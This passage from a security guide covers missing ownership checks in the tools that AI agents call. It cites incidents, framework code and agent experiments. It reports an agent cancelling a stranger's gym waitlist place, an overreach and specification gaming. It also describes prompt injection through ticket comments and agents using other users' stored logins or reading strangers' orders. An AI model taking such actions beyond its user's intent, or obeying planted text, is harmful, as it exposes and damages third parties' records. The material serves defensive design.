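Chat products also store conversations as records, which need the same protection as tickets. Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* describes how the researcher Sandeep Hodkasia edited one of his own prompts and saw in the network traffic that Meta AI gave it a number. Changing that number gave access to other people's private prompts. In August 2026, a flaw in Kibana, a tool for searching and charting data, appeared under MITRE's CWE-639. A logged-in user could read or modify another user's conversation with Kibana's AI Assistant by supplying the conversation's ID,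 although it was hard to guess. People were talking to a model in both products, but the vulnerable request went from the user's own software to the server.

MetaMCP is harder to classify, because it is a gateway through which agents reach MCP tools. Up to version 2.4.22, it looked up each connection's session using only an ID the client sent in a request header. It checked who owned the web address the client was using, but not who owned the session. An attacker who sent another customer's session ID could therefore list and run that customer's private tools, using credentials the customer had supplied. The attacker didn't have to guess the ID, because a status page showed the IDs of active sessions without requiring a login.

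The client software writes that header, so a model doesn't choose the session ID. If a server looked up one of the newer MCP handles, such as a `basket_id`, the way MetaMCP looked up sessions, it would make the same mistake with an ID supplied by the model.

CreditNirvana's failure came one step earlier, when the server identified the user making the request. The company runs a debt-collection platform in India and sells AI agents that phone borrowers. *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (David, 2026) summarizes the researcher Eaton Zveare's findings. The main platform relied on a username in the browser's request and ignored the login token. Another part of the API returned a list of more than 10,000 users without requiring a login, so an attacker could act as any of them, including an administrator. The flaw exposed 6.6 million accounts, some of which contained ID cards and full credit reports.

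An ownership check gives no protection against this. Suppose the support desk took the account number from the request:

```
GET /tickets/48211?account_id=42
Cookie: session=(a valid session for account 17)
```

The server loads ticket 48211, finds that its owner is account 42, compares that with the 42 in the request and returns the ticket. The account numbers match, but that doesn't show that Ana owns the ticket, because she chose both the ticket and the account number. An agent tool with a `user_id` argument can fail in the same way. At CreditNirvana, though, the browser supplied the username and no model was involved.

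CreditNirvana had a second, unrelated flaw in the web page for its AI call center, which contained a secret API key that anyone could extract and use to reach 315,000 call recordings. The company fixed both flaws on June 2, 2026, the day it learned of them, and David found no report that anyone besides Zveare had used them.

### The gym booking

On August 10, 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man's AI agent had removed a stranger from a gym's waitlist. News Radio KOTA's *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (2026) identifies the man as Andrew Bird, head of AI at the software company Affinda. Bird was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with Anthropic's Claude as the model, to try to book a popular class.

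The agent got past two restrictions, and only one of them protected another person's record. The other limited how far ahead members could book. According to it-daily's *Autonomous Hack Targets Gym Booking*, the gym apparently enforced this limit only on its website and not in the API behind it. An ownership check would have allowed the booking because the reservation was Bird's own.

The other failure was broken object-level authorization. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* quotes the messages in which the agent told Bird how the API had responded:

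| API operation | Result when the agent acted on another member's place |
|---|---|
| `createReservation` | Refused with error 403 |
| `joinWaitlist` | Refused with error 403 |
| `cancelReservation` | Accepted |

If these messages are accurate, the API could identify the caller and enforced that identity in two operations. It did not check whether the caller owned the reservation they asked to cancel.

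The Next Web suggests that the developers considered who could take a place but forgot that someone could also lose one. The reason may also be more technical. A request to create a booking for someone has to identify that person, so the server can immediately compare the name with the session. A cancellation request may contain only a reservation ID, so the server has to load the reservation to find out whose it is. If the gym's API worked that way, the developers wrote the easy comparison and left out the one that needed a database lookup.

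Bird told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't, because `joinWaitlist` correctly refused to add somebody else. The stranger would have had to rejoin at the back of the line. The cancellation had moved Bird only from fourth place to third. Similarly, if the support desk's `close_ticket` tool had no ownership check but its `reopen_ticket` tool did, Ana's agent could close Ben's ticket and then be unable to reopen it.

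Accounts differ on whether Bird asked about moving up the waitlist before or after the agent cancelled the stranger's place. KOTA and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) both report that Bird asked first, while The Next Web, citing the ABC, reports that the cancellation came first. The order affects how much responsibility Bird bears. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had asked for something no legitimate feature could do. The order doesn't affect the diagnosis of the API, which would have accepted the cancellation in either case.

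A bigger uncertainty is that the diagnosis comes from the agent. Models' accounts of their own actions are sometimes wrong, and the booking company declined to discuss specific security issues. Bird's blog post about the episode is no longer online, and Bird turned down a BBC interview. The distinction between the three operations is specific and technically plausible, but it has not been independently confirmed.

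The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, responded the next day. ASD (2026) treated the incident as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves a goal in a way that its user didn't intend. It advised people to review and approve their agents' actions. That could have worked here, because Bird didn't want the stranger removed and would probably have refused. ASD also advised software developers to scan for vulnerabilities and use appropriate authentication. Better authentication would not have fixed this flaw, since the two 403 responses imply that the API had already identified which member was calling.

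The incident suggests one way agents make old web flaws more dangerous. Before, somebody had to look for the unprotected request, usually to test or attack the site. Bird, by contrast, wanted a place in a gym class. Software that tries different API operations for a user can find a missing check that the user would never have looked for. An API that has depended on customers using only the buttons provided is therefore less safe now, even if its customers are no more malicious than before.

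### Why the cases give no rate

These reports prove that developers of agent systems make this mistake. They don't show how often, because the number of published cases depends on three things that nobody has measured:

published cases = backends examined × share with the flaw × share of those findings that someone publishes

Suppose researchers published every flaw they found, and there were three published cases. The flaw could have been in 30% of the backends if they examined 10, or in 0.03% if they examined 10,000.

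The published cases are also an uneven sample. The public count is too low, because developers may never notice an unchecked tool, and a company that finds the flaw can fix it without telling anyone. But stories about AI agents attract attention, and repeated coverage can make one incident look like a trend. Dozens of outlets covered the gym booking within a day, according to The Next Web. A similar flaw exploited by hand would probably have drawn much less interest.

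The list of published flaws under MITRE's CWE-639 doesn't show how common the mistake is in agent systems, because it covers all kinds of software and leaves out products that researchers examined and found safe. The cases in this section would also be hard to collect from it. Shah's order chatbot became public through a blog post, GitLab lists CWE-639 as only one of three weakness categories for Grackle, and CreditNirvana's flaw, trusting a username, is classed as improper authentication.

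To estimate a rate, researchers have to choose the systems first and then report how many had the flaw. Landerer, Martinez and colleagues did this for a related problem when they examined 20 chatbot plugins for websites. They found that 8 of them (40%), in use on more than 1,500 sites, didn't verify the chat history sent back by the visitor's browser, so an attacker could manipulate the chatbot by inventing earlier messages. This is another case of a server trusting what the client sends, but it isn't a missing ownership check, so the 40% doesn't measure how common broken object-level authorization is. It is also an imprecise estimate for the chat history flaw. If the 20 plugins were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. An audit of three agent frameworks looked for missing authorization more directly, but three systems are too few to estimate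 a rate.

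## Listing the IDs a model can supply and removing those it should not

Developers reviewing an agent's backend can start by listing every argument the model can use to identify a record or a user. Some have to stay, such as `ticket_id`, because Ana may own several tickets and the model has to specify the right one. Developers can remove the arguments that identify the caller, since the server already has that information from Ana's login. The server still has to check the remaining IDs, but none of them can change whose account the request runs under.

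### Making the list

Suppose the support desk's agent has gained several tools since it could only read and close tickets. The reviewer's list might look like this:

| Argument | What it names | Where the right value comes from | How a wrong value could get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ticket_id` in `get_ticket` and `close_ticket` | One ticket | Ana's message or a `list_tickets` result | Ben's comment on a shared ticket mentions another ticket number |
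| `ticket_ids` in `merge_tickets` | A list of tickets | A `list_tickets` result | The model adds a number from its stored memory of an older chat |
| `ticket_id` and `comment_id` in `get_comment` | A comment and its parent ticket | A `get_ticket` result | The model pairs Ana's ticket with a comment from Ben's |
| `file_id` in `read_attachment` | An uploaded file | A `get_ticket` result | A help article that the model retrieved contains a file link |
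| `thread_id` in `recall_chat` | A stored conversation | The server's record of Ana's chats | The model makes one up |
| `account_id` in `list_tickets` | The caller | Ana's login | Ana types "I'm account 42" |
| `filters` in `search_tickets` | Anything the database can filter on | Ana's message | The model writes `{"account_id": 42}` |

Parent record IDs belong on the list because a handler can check access to the parent without checking that the child record belongs to it. If `get_comment` confirms that Ana owns ticket 48210 and then loads the comment by `comment_id` alone, Ana can read any comment at the desk by giving her own ticket number with that comment's ID.

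The list also has to include arguments that don't look like IDs, such as email addresses and usernames. Open-ended arguments are easier to miss. For example, MCP Toolbox, Google's server for offering database queries to agents as tools, supports a map parameter that accepts arbitrary keys and values. It also supports a template parameter that can hold a table name, which refers to every record in that table.

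Conversation and memory IDs need the same attention. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, uses a `thread_id` to select a conversation's history and stores long-term memories under a namespace and a key. The application normally sets these values. But if a memory tool lets the model write the namespace, and the developers use account numbers as namespaces, the model can open Ben's memories by writing his account number, 42.

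The best starting point is the tool descriptions the model receives, including those from any outside MCP server the agent connects to. The reviewer also has to read the handlers, because a handler may accept an argument that the tool's description leaves out.

### Where the model gets a value

Agents build tool-call arguments from user profiles, conversation history, retrieved documents and earlier tool results, according to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026). A model can also invent a value. The sample flight-search tool in Google's Toolbox documentation includes an instruction not to guess an airline code or flight number, which suggests that models sometimes do.

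All this text ends up in one context, so the model can use a value from one tool's output in any later call. If `get_ticket` returns a comment that Ben wrote, the model can copy a number from it into `close_ticket` or `merge_tickets`. If even one tool returns text from outsiders, the reviewer should count outsiders as a possible source for every argument the agent writes. With stored memory, a number that the model saves on Monday can reappear in a call on Friday.

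Dong and colleagues tested how much such text can affect arguments. They gave five model configurations a customer profile and asked for a tool call to prepare a product offer. To the prompt they added a memo, written like a launch checklist or an audit note, to press the model to include the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. In 40 of the 90 sessions where a stated policy restricted those details, the model put at least one of them in the arguments. The profiles were synthetic and none of the details was a record ID, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models supply wrong ticket numbers. But it means developers can't assume the user chose an argument just because the user started the conversation.

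### How this differs from a browser

Ana's browser automatically attaches her session cookie to every request, but an agent application has to be coded to add her identity to a tool call. Often it adds only its own service credential.

Many ordinary websites connect to their database through one shared account, so powerful credentials aren't new. But agent developers often put tools in front of an existing API that already checks ownership for browser users. If `get_ticket` calls that API with a key that may read everything, the old check passes for every ticket. Oracle's MCP server for databases copies the signed-in user's identity into the database session, where queries can filter by it. Oracle contrasts this with the arrangement in which every user reaches the database through one backend identity.

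The ID may also come from someone other than the logged-in user. On a website, the person who edits the ticket number is usually the one logged in. With an agent, Ben can write "close ticket 48210" in a comment on a ticket he shares with Ana. When Ana asks for a summary, the model reads the comment and may write a call to close that ticket, which runs under Ana's login.

A related problem on the web is cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Sites commonly defend against it by putting a secret value in their own forms, where the malicious page can't read it. That defense doesn't help here because the request comes from the desk's own agent. An ownership check wouldn't stop this call either, because 48210 is Ana's ticket.

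Finally, a wrong ID can arise without an attacker. When Ana clicks a link on her ticket page, her browser sends back the number the server put there, whereas a model has to write the number out again. It may swap two digits and request 48201, or match "the same problem as last time" to somebody else's ticket from a search result. The server should refuse the call either way, but locking Ana's account would be harsh. A plain error is more useful because the model can then check with her which ticket she meant.

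### Taking the account number out of the arguments

For each argument on the list, the reviewer can ask whether the server already knows the only correct value. For `account_id` in `list_tickets`, it does. This is the original tool:

```python
@tool
def list_tickets(account_id: int):
    """List a customer's support tickets."""
    return db.query(
        "SELECT id, title FROM tickets WHERE owner_id = ?",
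        [account_id])
```

The query is unsafe even though it contains an owner condition, because the model can supply the owner's ID. If Ana asks for the tickets of account 42, the model can write 42, and the database will return Ben's tickets. A reviewer who searched the code for queries without `owner_id` would miss this one.

The corrected version, in LangChain's current style, gets the number from the application:

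```python
@tool
def list_tickets(runtime: ToolRuntime[Caller]):
    """List the signed-in customer's support tickets."""
    account_id = runtime.context.account_id
    if account_id is None:
        raise NotSignedIn()
    return db.query(
        "SELECT id, title FROM tickets WHERE owner_id = ?",
        [account_id])
```

The SQL is identical. What has changed is the schema that the model receives, which no longer has any arguments:

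```
before:  {"account_id": integer}
after:   {}
```

If Ana now asks for account 42's tickets, the model can only call `list_tickets()`, which returns her own. The model might still describe them as account 42's, which would be confusing but wouldn't leak that account's data. Developers can make this mistake less likely by including the name of Ana's account in the result.

The advice for web APIs is much the same. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* tells developers to use IDs stored in the session instead of those the client sends. This works for values that are fixed once Ana has logged in, but taken literally it can't cover every ID, because the session doesn't show which of her tickets she is asking about.

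Whether a model can supply a `tenant_id`, which identifies a customer organization, depends on how many organizations the user belongs to. If Ana belongs to one company, the server should fill in the ID. If she works for two, both values are legitimate, and the safest arrangement is for her to choose a company from a menu on the website. The server then checks her membership and stores the choice in her session, so the model never writes the company's ID.

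### What the frameworks do

Agent frameworks have features for this because the problem is well known. LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools* warns that letting the model control the user ID may create a security risk. The guide covers an older feature, `InjectedToolArg`, with which a developer marks an argument as one that the application will supply. Its example is a tool that saves a user's favorite pets:

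```python
def update_favorite_pets(
    pets: List[str],
    user_id: Annotated[str, InjectedToolArg]
)
```

LangChain produces two schemas from this function. The schema shown to the model lists only `pets`. The schema used to validate the finished call also lists `user_id`, because application code has to add it before the tool runs. The guide's code sets `user_id` on every call and overwrites any existing value. If the code instead added `user_id` only when it was missing, a model could supply its own value, even though its schema doesn't list that argument, and the validation schema would accept it.

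LangChain's newer `ToolRuntime` reduces that work. The framework passes the `runtime` object to the tool and hides it from the model, and the context inside can't change during a run. The developer fills in the context when starting the agent, as LangChain shows with a user's name. At the support desk, the line would be:

```python
agent.invoke(
    {"messages": messages},
    context=Caller(account_id=session.account_id))
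```

Google's Toolbox takes the value from a login token. Toolbox's *AuthServices* calls the feature authenticated parameters. A developer writes the query in a configuration file and links a parameter to a claim, which is one field in a signed token from a login provider such as Google:

```yaml
kind: tool
name: list_tickets
type: postgres-sql
source: support-db
statement: |
  SELECT id, title FROM tickets WHERE owner_sub = $1
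description: List the signed-in customer's support tickets
parameters:
  - name: owner_sub
    type: string
    description: Filled from the login token
    authServices:
      - name: desk-login
        field: sub
```

The server decodes the token and fills in `owner_sub` itself, so a value the model writes has no effect. The `sub` claim contains the login provider's ID for Ana, which is unlikely to be 17, so the desk also has to store the provider's ID with her account.

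Toolbox's authorized invocation setting is easy to confuse with authenticated parameters. It rejects calls that lack a valid token but doesn't restrict the parameters. A `list_tickets` tool with that setting and an ordinary `account_id` parameter would make Ana log in and then let her ask for account 42. Requiring login for the whole server isn't a substitute either. Toolbox's *Generic OIDC Auth* describes that as a separate mode, which reads the token from the standard authorization header, whereas authenticated parameters need a token in a custom header.

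Genkit, another Google framework, keeps the caller's identity in what it calls the action context. The application attaches a small set of values, such as a user ID and a tenant, to each request. Every tool that runs during the request can read them, and Genkit never sends them to the model. According to Genkit's *Passing information through context*, this is because a prompt injection can make the model choose someone else's user ID if a tool takes one as input. The document's sample `listOrders` tool takes no arguments and returns an error if the context contains no user.

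Developers who use Genkit have to write the function that verifies the token and puts the result in the context. An application can have several such functions, and a later one overwrites any value an earlier one set under the same name. These functions can also read the request body, so a carelessly added one could replace a verified user ID with an ID copied from the body.

### Filling in the right value

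These features don't help if the application fills in an identity it hasn't verified. Model Context Protocol's *Dependencies*, part of the documentation for MCP's Python toolkit, warns that request headers are client-supplied input and should never serve as an identity. Toolbox and Genkit do read tokens from headers, but a server can check a token's signature, whereas anyone can send a header that reads `account: 42`.

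"Context" can be untrustworthy for the same reason. IBM's *Context variables*, written for its agent platform, advises developers to put user IDs, roles and tenant identifiers in the signed token. The platform also accepts context from the web page that contains the chat window, and that page can change the context before each message. Since the page runs in Ana's browser, she could probably change the context too.

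Sometimes the identity never reaches the tool. In the LangChain forum thread *How to use InjectedToolArg in AgentExecutor*, Ming-doan asked why a tool wasn't receiving a user token. The answer was that `AgentExecutor`, an older LangChain component for running agents, doesn't inject these values. A reply in *How to pass runtime to dynamically bind tools?* explains that custom code that bypasses LangChain's standard tool runner has the same limitation. In both cases the tool stopped with an error about a missing field, which is inconvenient but safe.

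The quick fix can be worse. One reply to Ming-doan suggested making the token optional so that validation would pass. Optional identities are dangerous in handlers like this one:

```python
query = "SELECT id, title FROM tickets"
if account_id:
    query += " WHERE owner_id = ?"
```

If the handler receives no account number, it returns every ticket at the desk. The same issue arises with MCP's C# toolkit, which can pass the signed-in user to a tool without listing the user in the tool's schema. Model Context Protocol's *Identity and Role Propagation* explains that if the developer allows null, the value is null when nobody has logged in. The sample tool then greets the visitor as "anonymous", which is fine for a greeting, but `list_tickets` has to refuse the call when there is no user.

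An identity can also be genuine but belong to the wrong person. Ming-doan eventually solved the problem by building a new tool for every request, with the user's token inside it, but worried that this would be slow. Reusing one agent might be faster, but if it was built with Ana's token, Ben's requests would run with that token too. Toolbox applications have a similar risk, because the developer writes a function that fetches the current user's token, and the documentation mentions caching as an advantage. A server that handles many people at once needs a separate cache entry for each user.

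### Visitors who have not logged in

Guest customers, like those of the shop chatbots that leaked order details, have no session from which the server could fill in an identity.

If the customer has an account, the simplest solution is to ask for a login when one is needed. Anthropic's *Lazy authentication for MCP servers* describes a server that lets anyone browse a product catalog but requires a login when the agent calls a protected tool, such as one for order history. In Claude, Anthropic's assistant, a "Connect" card appears in the conversation, and Claude repeats the call once the user has logged in. The protected tool has to be visible before login, or the model would never call it. The server therefore can't hide protected tools from anonymous visitors, a common precaution that the authorization filters in MCP's C# toolkit implement.

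Chat platforms may already record whether a visitor has logged in. Genesys' *Authenticated web messaging attributes* lists a read-only variable for this, `Message.IsAuthenticated`. It is only true or false, so a tool that looks up orders still needs a separate value that identifies the customer.

For guests, an email address or order number is evidence that the server has to weigh. The model may pass it along, but the server should decide whether it is good enough and record the outcome where the model can't write. Three tools would do it:

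```
start_check(order_number, email)   sends a code to the email address stored with the order
finish_check(code)                 marks this chat as verified for that order
get_order()                        returns the order for which the chat is verified
```

The code must go to the address in the shop's database, never to the one in the call. `start_check` should also give the same reply whether or not the details match, because different replies would reveal which customers placed which orders. With a six-digit code and five tries, a guesser has a 1 in 200,000 chance for each code, so the shop also has to limit how many codes anyone can request.

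A code sent by email is better evidence of identity than an order number and email address, because it shows that the visitor can read the customer's mail. A shop that finds codes too much trouble could accept the order number and email address together, with a strict limit on attempts, and open only that order.

The code doesn't have to pass through the model. In MCP's Python toolkit, a tool can depend on a function that asks the user a question through the client software. By default, the tool doesn't run if the user declines. Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, that function may run again after the user answers. If it is used to verify guests and it generates and emails a code before asking the question, it could send a second code and reject the first. The application should create the code in a separate step and store it.

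### Staff agents that serve many customers

Carla works at the support desk and uses an agent to help with customers' tickets. The server can fill in Carla's identity from her login, but that doesn't determine whose tickets `list_tickets` should return, because she is allowed to see any customer's. If the developers restore the `account_id` argument, the model will again choose the customer. An ownership check based on Carla's rights would allow any customer the model chose, even if the choice came from a sentence Ben planted in a ticket.

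The developers can separate the two questions. Carla's login establishes who she is, and the session also stores one active customer, whom she selects outside the conversation. When she opens Ana's case in the staff website, or Ana arrives through a chat in which she has logged in, the server records account 17. The handler uses both values:

```python
staff = runtime.context.staff_id            # Carla, from her login
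customer = runtime.context.active_account   # 17, from the case she opened
require_can_serve(staff, customer)
```

`list_tickets()` then returns Ana's tickets and has no argument the model could use to request Ben's. The model still supplies ticket numbers, which must be checked against account 17 as well as against what Carla may see. If a customer phones, Carla has to verify the caller's identity before she opens the case, because the lock only keeps the agent on the customer she picked.

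The lock works only if the model can't change it. A tool called `set_active_customer(account_id)` would defeat it. LangChain's context is a good place for the lock because it stays fixed during a run. Tools can update the framework's separate "state", so state is a poor place for it. *Runtime and Tool Context*, from the JavaScript toolkit AI SDK, advises developers to treat context as immutable inside tools and change it only in application code between steps.

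OpenAI's agent toolkit requires more care. *Context Management* describes a context object that tools can modify, and an agent that runs as a tool inside another agent shares that object by default. If a handler in the inner agent changed the active customer, the outer agent's next call would go to the new customer's account. Developers could store the active customer on the server and give tools no way to change it.

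When Carla moves from Ana's case to Ben's, the application should also start a new conversation. Otherwise Ana's details and any instructions hidden in her tickets remain in the model's context, and her details could end up in a reply to Ben. In LangChain, that means using a new `thread_id` for each case.

Some staff work involves several customers, such as finding everyone affected by an outage. Carla could use a separate agent for that, with a search tool that returns ticket numbers and fault categories but no message text, and no tools that change anything. Keeping customers separate is easier in overnight jobs. In Genkit's documentation, background workers set the user in the context before each run, so a job that summarizes tickets can loop through the accounts and handle each one in its own run.

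## Whether the model can be relied on to refuse other people's records

Even when the server fills in Ana's account number, the model still writes the `ticket_id`, and something has to decide whether Ana may have ticket 48211. The cheapest option is to ask the model to decide. The developers leave the tool handlers alone and add two lines to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation:

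```
The signed-in customer is Ana (account 17).
Only read or close tickets that belong to this customer.
```

A written policy is now the desk's only access rule for tickets.

### The case for a written rule

The rule takes minutes to write and needs no backend change, so a company that rents its ticketing software and can't edit the vendor's code can still use it. A model can also use information that comparing account numbers leaves out. For instance, it might detect that an instruction to close a ticket came from a comment and not from Ana.

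Capable models also refuse many suspicious requests. *I red-teamed Oracle APEX 26.1's new AI Agent feature* describes a May 2026 test in which a developer tried ten attack patterns on an agent built with Oracle APEX, a tool for making database applications, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. The agent had a weak system prompt, no security settings and deliberately permissive tools. Claude refused seven of the ten attacks, and the developer concluded that the other three needed a defense in the tools. Ten patterns on one model are too few for a reliable rate, and an attacker who finds one that works can keep using it.

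### Written policy in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a well-known test of customer-service agents, relies on this design. It simulates a shop with 500 users and 1,000 orders, where one language model plays the customer and another is the agent. The agent's system prompt contains the shop's policy, which requires it to identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code, and then help only that customer.

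The tools don't enforce that last rule. The one for exchanging items takes these arguments:

```python
def exchange_delivered_order_items(
    data, order_id, item_ids, new_item_ids, payment_method_id)
```

Here `data` is the shop's database, and the model supplies the other arguments. The function checks that the order exists, that the shop has delivered it and that the items are in it. No argument identifies the caller, so the function can't compare the caller with the order's owner. The shop also rejects a payment method that is missing from the user's profile, but that profile is presumably the order owner's, since the function has no caller to look up. If so, the check matches the payment method to the order's owner without verifying who is in the chat.

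Reads have the same gap. Yao and colleagues define a tool's result as depending only on the database and the call, so `get_order_details` returns the same order no matter who is asking.

This is reasonable in a benchmark, since a test of rule-following has to include rules that the agent could break. It becomes broken object-level authorization if a developer copies the tools into a real shop. A good score wouldn't reveal the problem, because the benchmark compares the final database with the expected one and checks the agent's replies for required information. An exchange on the wrong order would fail, but reading a stranger's order leaves the database unchanged and doesn't lower the score.

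The scores are also weak evidence of whether the agent used the policy. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's success rate on retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that the model mostly succeeded through common sense. On airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the benchmark still gives agents a written policy. *J-tau* (2026) reports that some of the benchmark's tasks remain unsolvable or lack a single right answer.

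### The Verdict storefront experiment

Pixelworx's *AI Agents Don't Know Whose Data They're Looking At* describes a 2026 experiment that tested reads and changes separately. The person who ran it develops Verdict, a package that adds authorization checks to agents built with the web framework Laravel. The developer built a small fake storefront, gave an agent tools to look up and cancel orders, and asked it to cancel a stranger's order and to look one up. Three models received both requests, with and without an authorization check in the tools.

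Without the check, the most advanced of the three models refused every cancellation but completed every lookup. According to the headline of the developer's post, this model was Claude Sonnet 5, and it read another customer's order 100 times out of 100. With the check, none of the models leaked anything, and customers could still ask about their own orders.

The shop chatbots described earlier also gave out customers' addresses through lookups. A team that tested only cancellations on Sonnet 5 could have concluded that the agent protected other people's orders.

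Pixelworx reports, without giving counts, that a smaller open-weight model leaked the order less consistently than the more heavily safety-trained one. It concludes that better training didn't narrow the gap, but the evidence is too weak to support this. A small model may leak less because it sometimes fails to call the tool at all. According to the documentation for fissible's *verdict-storefront*, a demonstration version of the shop, one small model, Gemma 3 4B, never calls tools. It would leak nothing in this test but would be useless as a support agent.

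The experiment also covers only one invented shop and three models, and its author has an interest in showing that the package works. The 100 lookups are therefore good evidence that Sonnet 5 could fail completely in this setup, but weak evidence of how often agents elsewhere would. The zeros with the check are easier to believe because the shop's server searches only the signed-in customer's own orders, so looking up a stranger's order number returns nothing.

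That refusal also stays the same if the customer tries again. With a model, a customer can keep rephrasing the request until one version succeeds. With fissible's *verdict* package, every retry goes through the same check, according to its documentation.

### Why a lookup looks legitimate

Pixelworx suggests that the cancellation request triggered caution the model had learned in training, whereas the lookup seemed like ordinary use of the tool. The storefront test doesn't establish this, but another experiment found a similar tendency. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tools that could reach private data in eight settings. All seven retrieved significantly more than the user's request authorized, and the best predictor of the excess was how specific the request was. The results fit the explanation that a model may fail the task if it reads too little but usually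 faces no penalty for reading too much. The study concerns unnecessary data in general, so it doesn't show how often models open another customer's records.

There is also a limit that no amount of caution can remove. Suppose the model receives the question "What's happening with ticket 48211?" and has no information about who owns the ticket. Ana and Ben could both send those words. Even if the prompt names the customer, nothing connects either name with the ticket, so the model has no basis for treating them differently. If it refuses such questions with probability *r*, then:

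```
chance that Ana gets Ben's ticket               = 1 - r
chance that the agent turns Ben away wrongly    = r
```

The two errors always add up to 1, so changing *r* through training or a stricter prompt only trades leaks for wrongful refusals. This makes Sonnet 5's record on cancellations hard to judge. We would need to know how often the unguarded agent let customers cancel their own orders to tell whether it recognized strangers' orders or just tended to refuse any cancellation.

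The wording of the storefront requests also matters. If it made clear that the order belonged to somebody else, Sonnet 5 read the order despite having the information it needed to refuse, which is worse than failing to guess whose order it was.

At the support desk, the model could identify the ticket's owner from the tool's result. Ben's ticket comes back with `owner_id: 42`, and the model could compare that with Ana's ID, 17, and withhold the contents. But by then the ticket is in the conversation, where a later answer might reveal it, and if the call was `close_ticket`, the ticket is already closed.

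Models also get ownership wrong. In one recorded run of the demonstration shop, a customer, Alice, asked for every order containing a particular lamp. She had one such order, and so did another customer, Bruno. The server returned only Alice's order, but the model told her it was Bruno's. This was harmless because the server had left out Bruno's order. If it had returned both, a model that mistook Bruno's order for Alice's could have given it to her.

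### Telling the model who owns what

The obvious response is to give the model the missing fact. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested this with stored logins. The agents worked in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and kept notes from earlier sessions in a memory shared by several people. In the main test, the researchers replaced one of the current user's logins with someone else's valid login.

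When no owner was named, each of seven models used the wrong person's login in 28 to 33 of its 35 runs. They changed that person's account in 4 to 15 of those runs. Agents seldom checked whose account they had entered. Some still passed the benchmark's success test. In one run, an agent bought the requested earbuds with the other user's saved card and passed all nine checks.

Adding "Earlier session for" and the owner's name to the start of otherwise identical notes reduced misuse from 92 cases to 1 across 305 pairs of runs. This is the best evidence for relying on the model, and it suggests that many of these failures come from missing information.

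A firmer instruction did much less. In a version of the test without owners' names, the researchers added a sentence telling the agent to use a stored login only if it belonged to the person making the request:

| Model | Misuse without the sentence | Misuse with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 of 35 | 13 of 35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 of 35 | 25 of 35 |

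The sentence stated the right rule, but the agent's only hint that the login was someone else's was a mismatch between the username and the requester's details.

The model also needs to be told who is asking. When So and colleagues removed the line that introduced the user, agents misused logins in 9 of 95 runs even though the notes named the owners, compared with 1 of 390 with the line present. The owner's name must also be correct. When every note wrongly named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5 used the other person's login in 13 and 19 of 35 runs, respectively. They did so in 32 and 30 runs when the false name came at the front of a short record. An unverified claim in the prompt also led the agents to enter another person's account in 9 and 8 of 10 runs.

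The setup was deliberately risky, and a login, unlike a ticket number, carries permission with it. When agents could retrieve ordinary notes from the shared memory, misuse was rare. But a support desk that relies on the model would also depend on names being correct. If Ana types "I'm Ben, from a new account", the model has to decide whether to accept her claim.

### Stricter instructions in newer models

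More recent models might follow a strict policy better. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, published in November 2026, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol in a customer-service benchmark where a customer's details could fit more than one account. With a note added, Claude Opus 5.5 still made 9 changes to the wrong account and GPT-6.1 sol made 5. In ten of those 14 cases, the agent went ahead after a reply that didn't settle which account was the customer's. In the other four, the customer told the agent to continue with an account that it had already called verified.

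An extra sentence in the policy eliminated all 14 errors, but only because the agents stopped making any changes. The policy let them verify these customers only by email address, and the simulated customers didn't have one. Real customers usually know their email address, so a real shop's agents would be less likely to stop making changes altogether. Still, the extra sentence raised *r* to 1 without helping the models tell one account from another. A more complete account lookup also eliminated the wrong-account changes, which again suggests that the errors came from missing facts.

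Rules in prompts also work unevenly across models. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) gave models written rules about which tools they could use, and the models chose a forbidden tool in 4.0% to 37.0% of 200 tasks, depending on the model. The models had to call a tool and couldn't decline, which may have raised the error rates. With the forbidden tools hidden, the rate was zero. Hiding `get_ticket` from Ana isn't an option, because she needs it for her own tickets.

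Dong and colleagues likewise found that explicit policy language reduced unauthorized disclosures, but not consistently across models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that seven models varied substantially in their susceptibility to internal-address attacks. If a desk relies on a written rule for access control, switching models may therefore change how well that control works.

To give the model reliable facts, the server has to establish that the caller is account 17 and that ticket 48211 belongs to account 42. Once it has both account numbers, it can do the ownership check itself. Passing them to a model adds a chance of error to a comparison that ordinary code always gets right. Having to look up both numbers also weakens the argument that a prompt avoids backend changes. Even a company that rents its ticketing software can often put the comparison in its own tool handler, if the vendor's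 API returns the ticket's owner.

A 2026 Laravel News tutorial strengthens the prompt and screens incoming messages for a support agent whose order lookup had leaked another customer's data. According to the tutorial, though, the leak was closed by limiting the lookup tool to the signed-in user's orders, whatever order ID the model sends.

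## Checking each record on the server before the tool acts

Once the server has taken Ana's account number from her login, the check itself is short. The model has written `get_ticket(48211)`, the caller is account 17, and the handler should return the ticket only if account 17 may see it. The unsafe version receives Ana's identity and never uses it:

```python
def get_ticket(caller, ticket_id):
    return db.one("SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE id = ?", [ticket_id])
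```

The safe version adds the owner condition:

```python
def get_ticket(caller, ticket_id):
    ticket = db.one(
        "SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE id = ? AND owner_id = ?",
        [ticket_id, caller.account_id])
    if ticket is None:
        raise NotFound()
    return ticket
```

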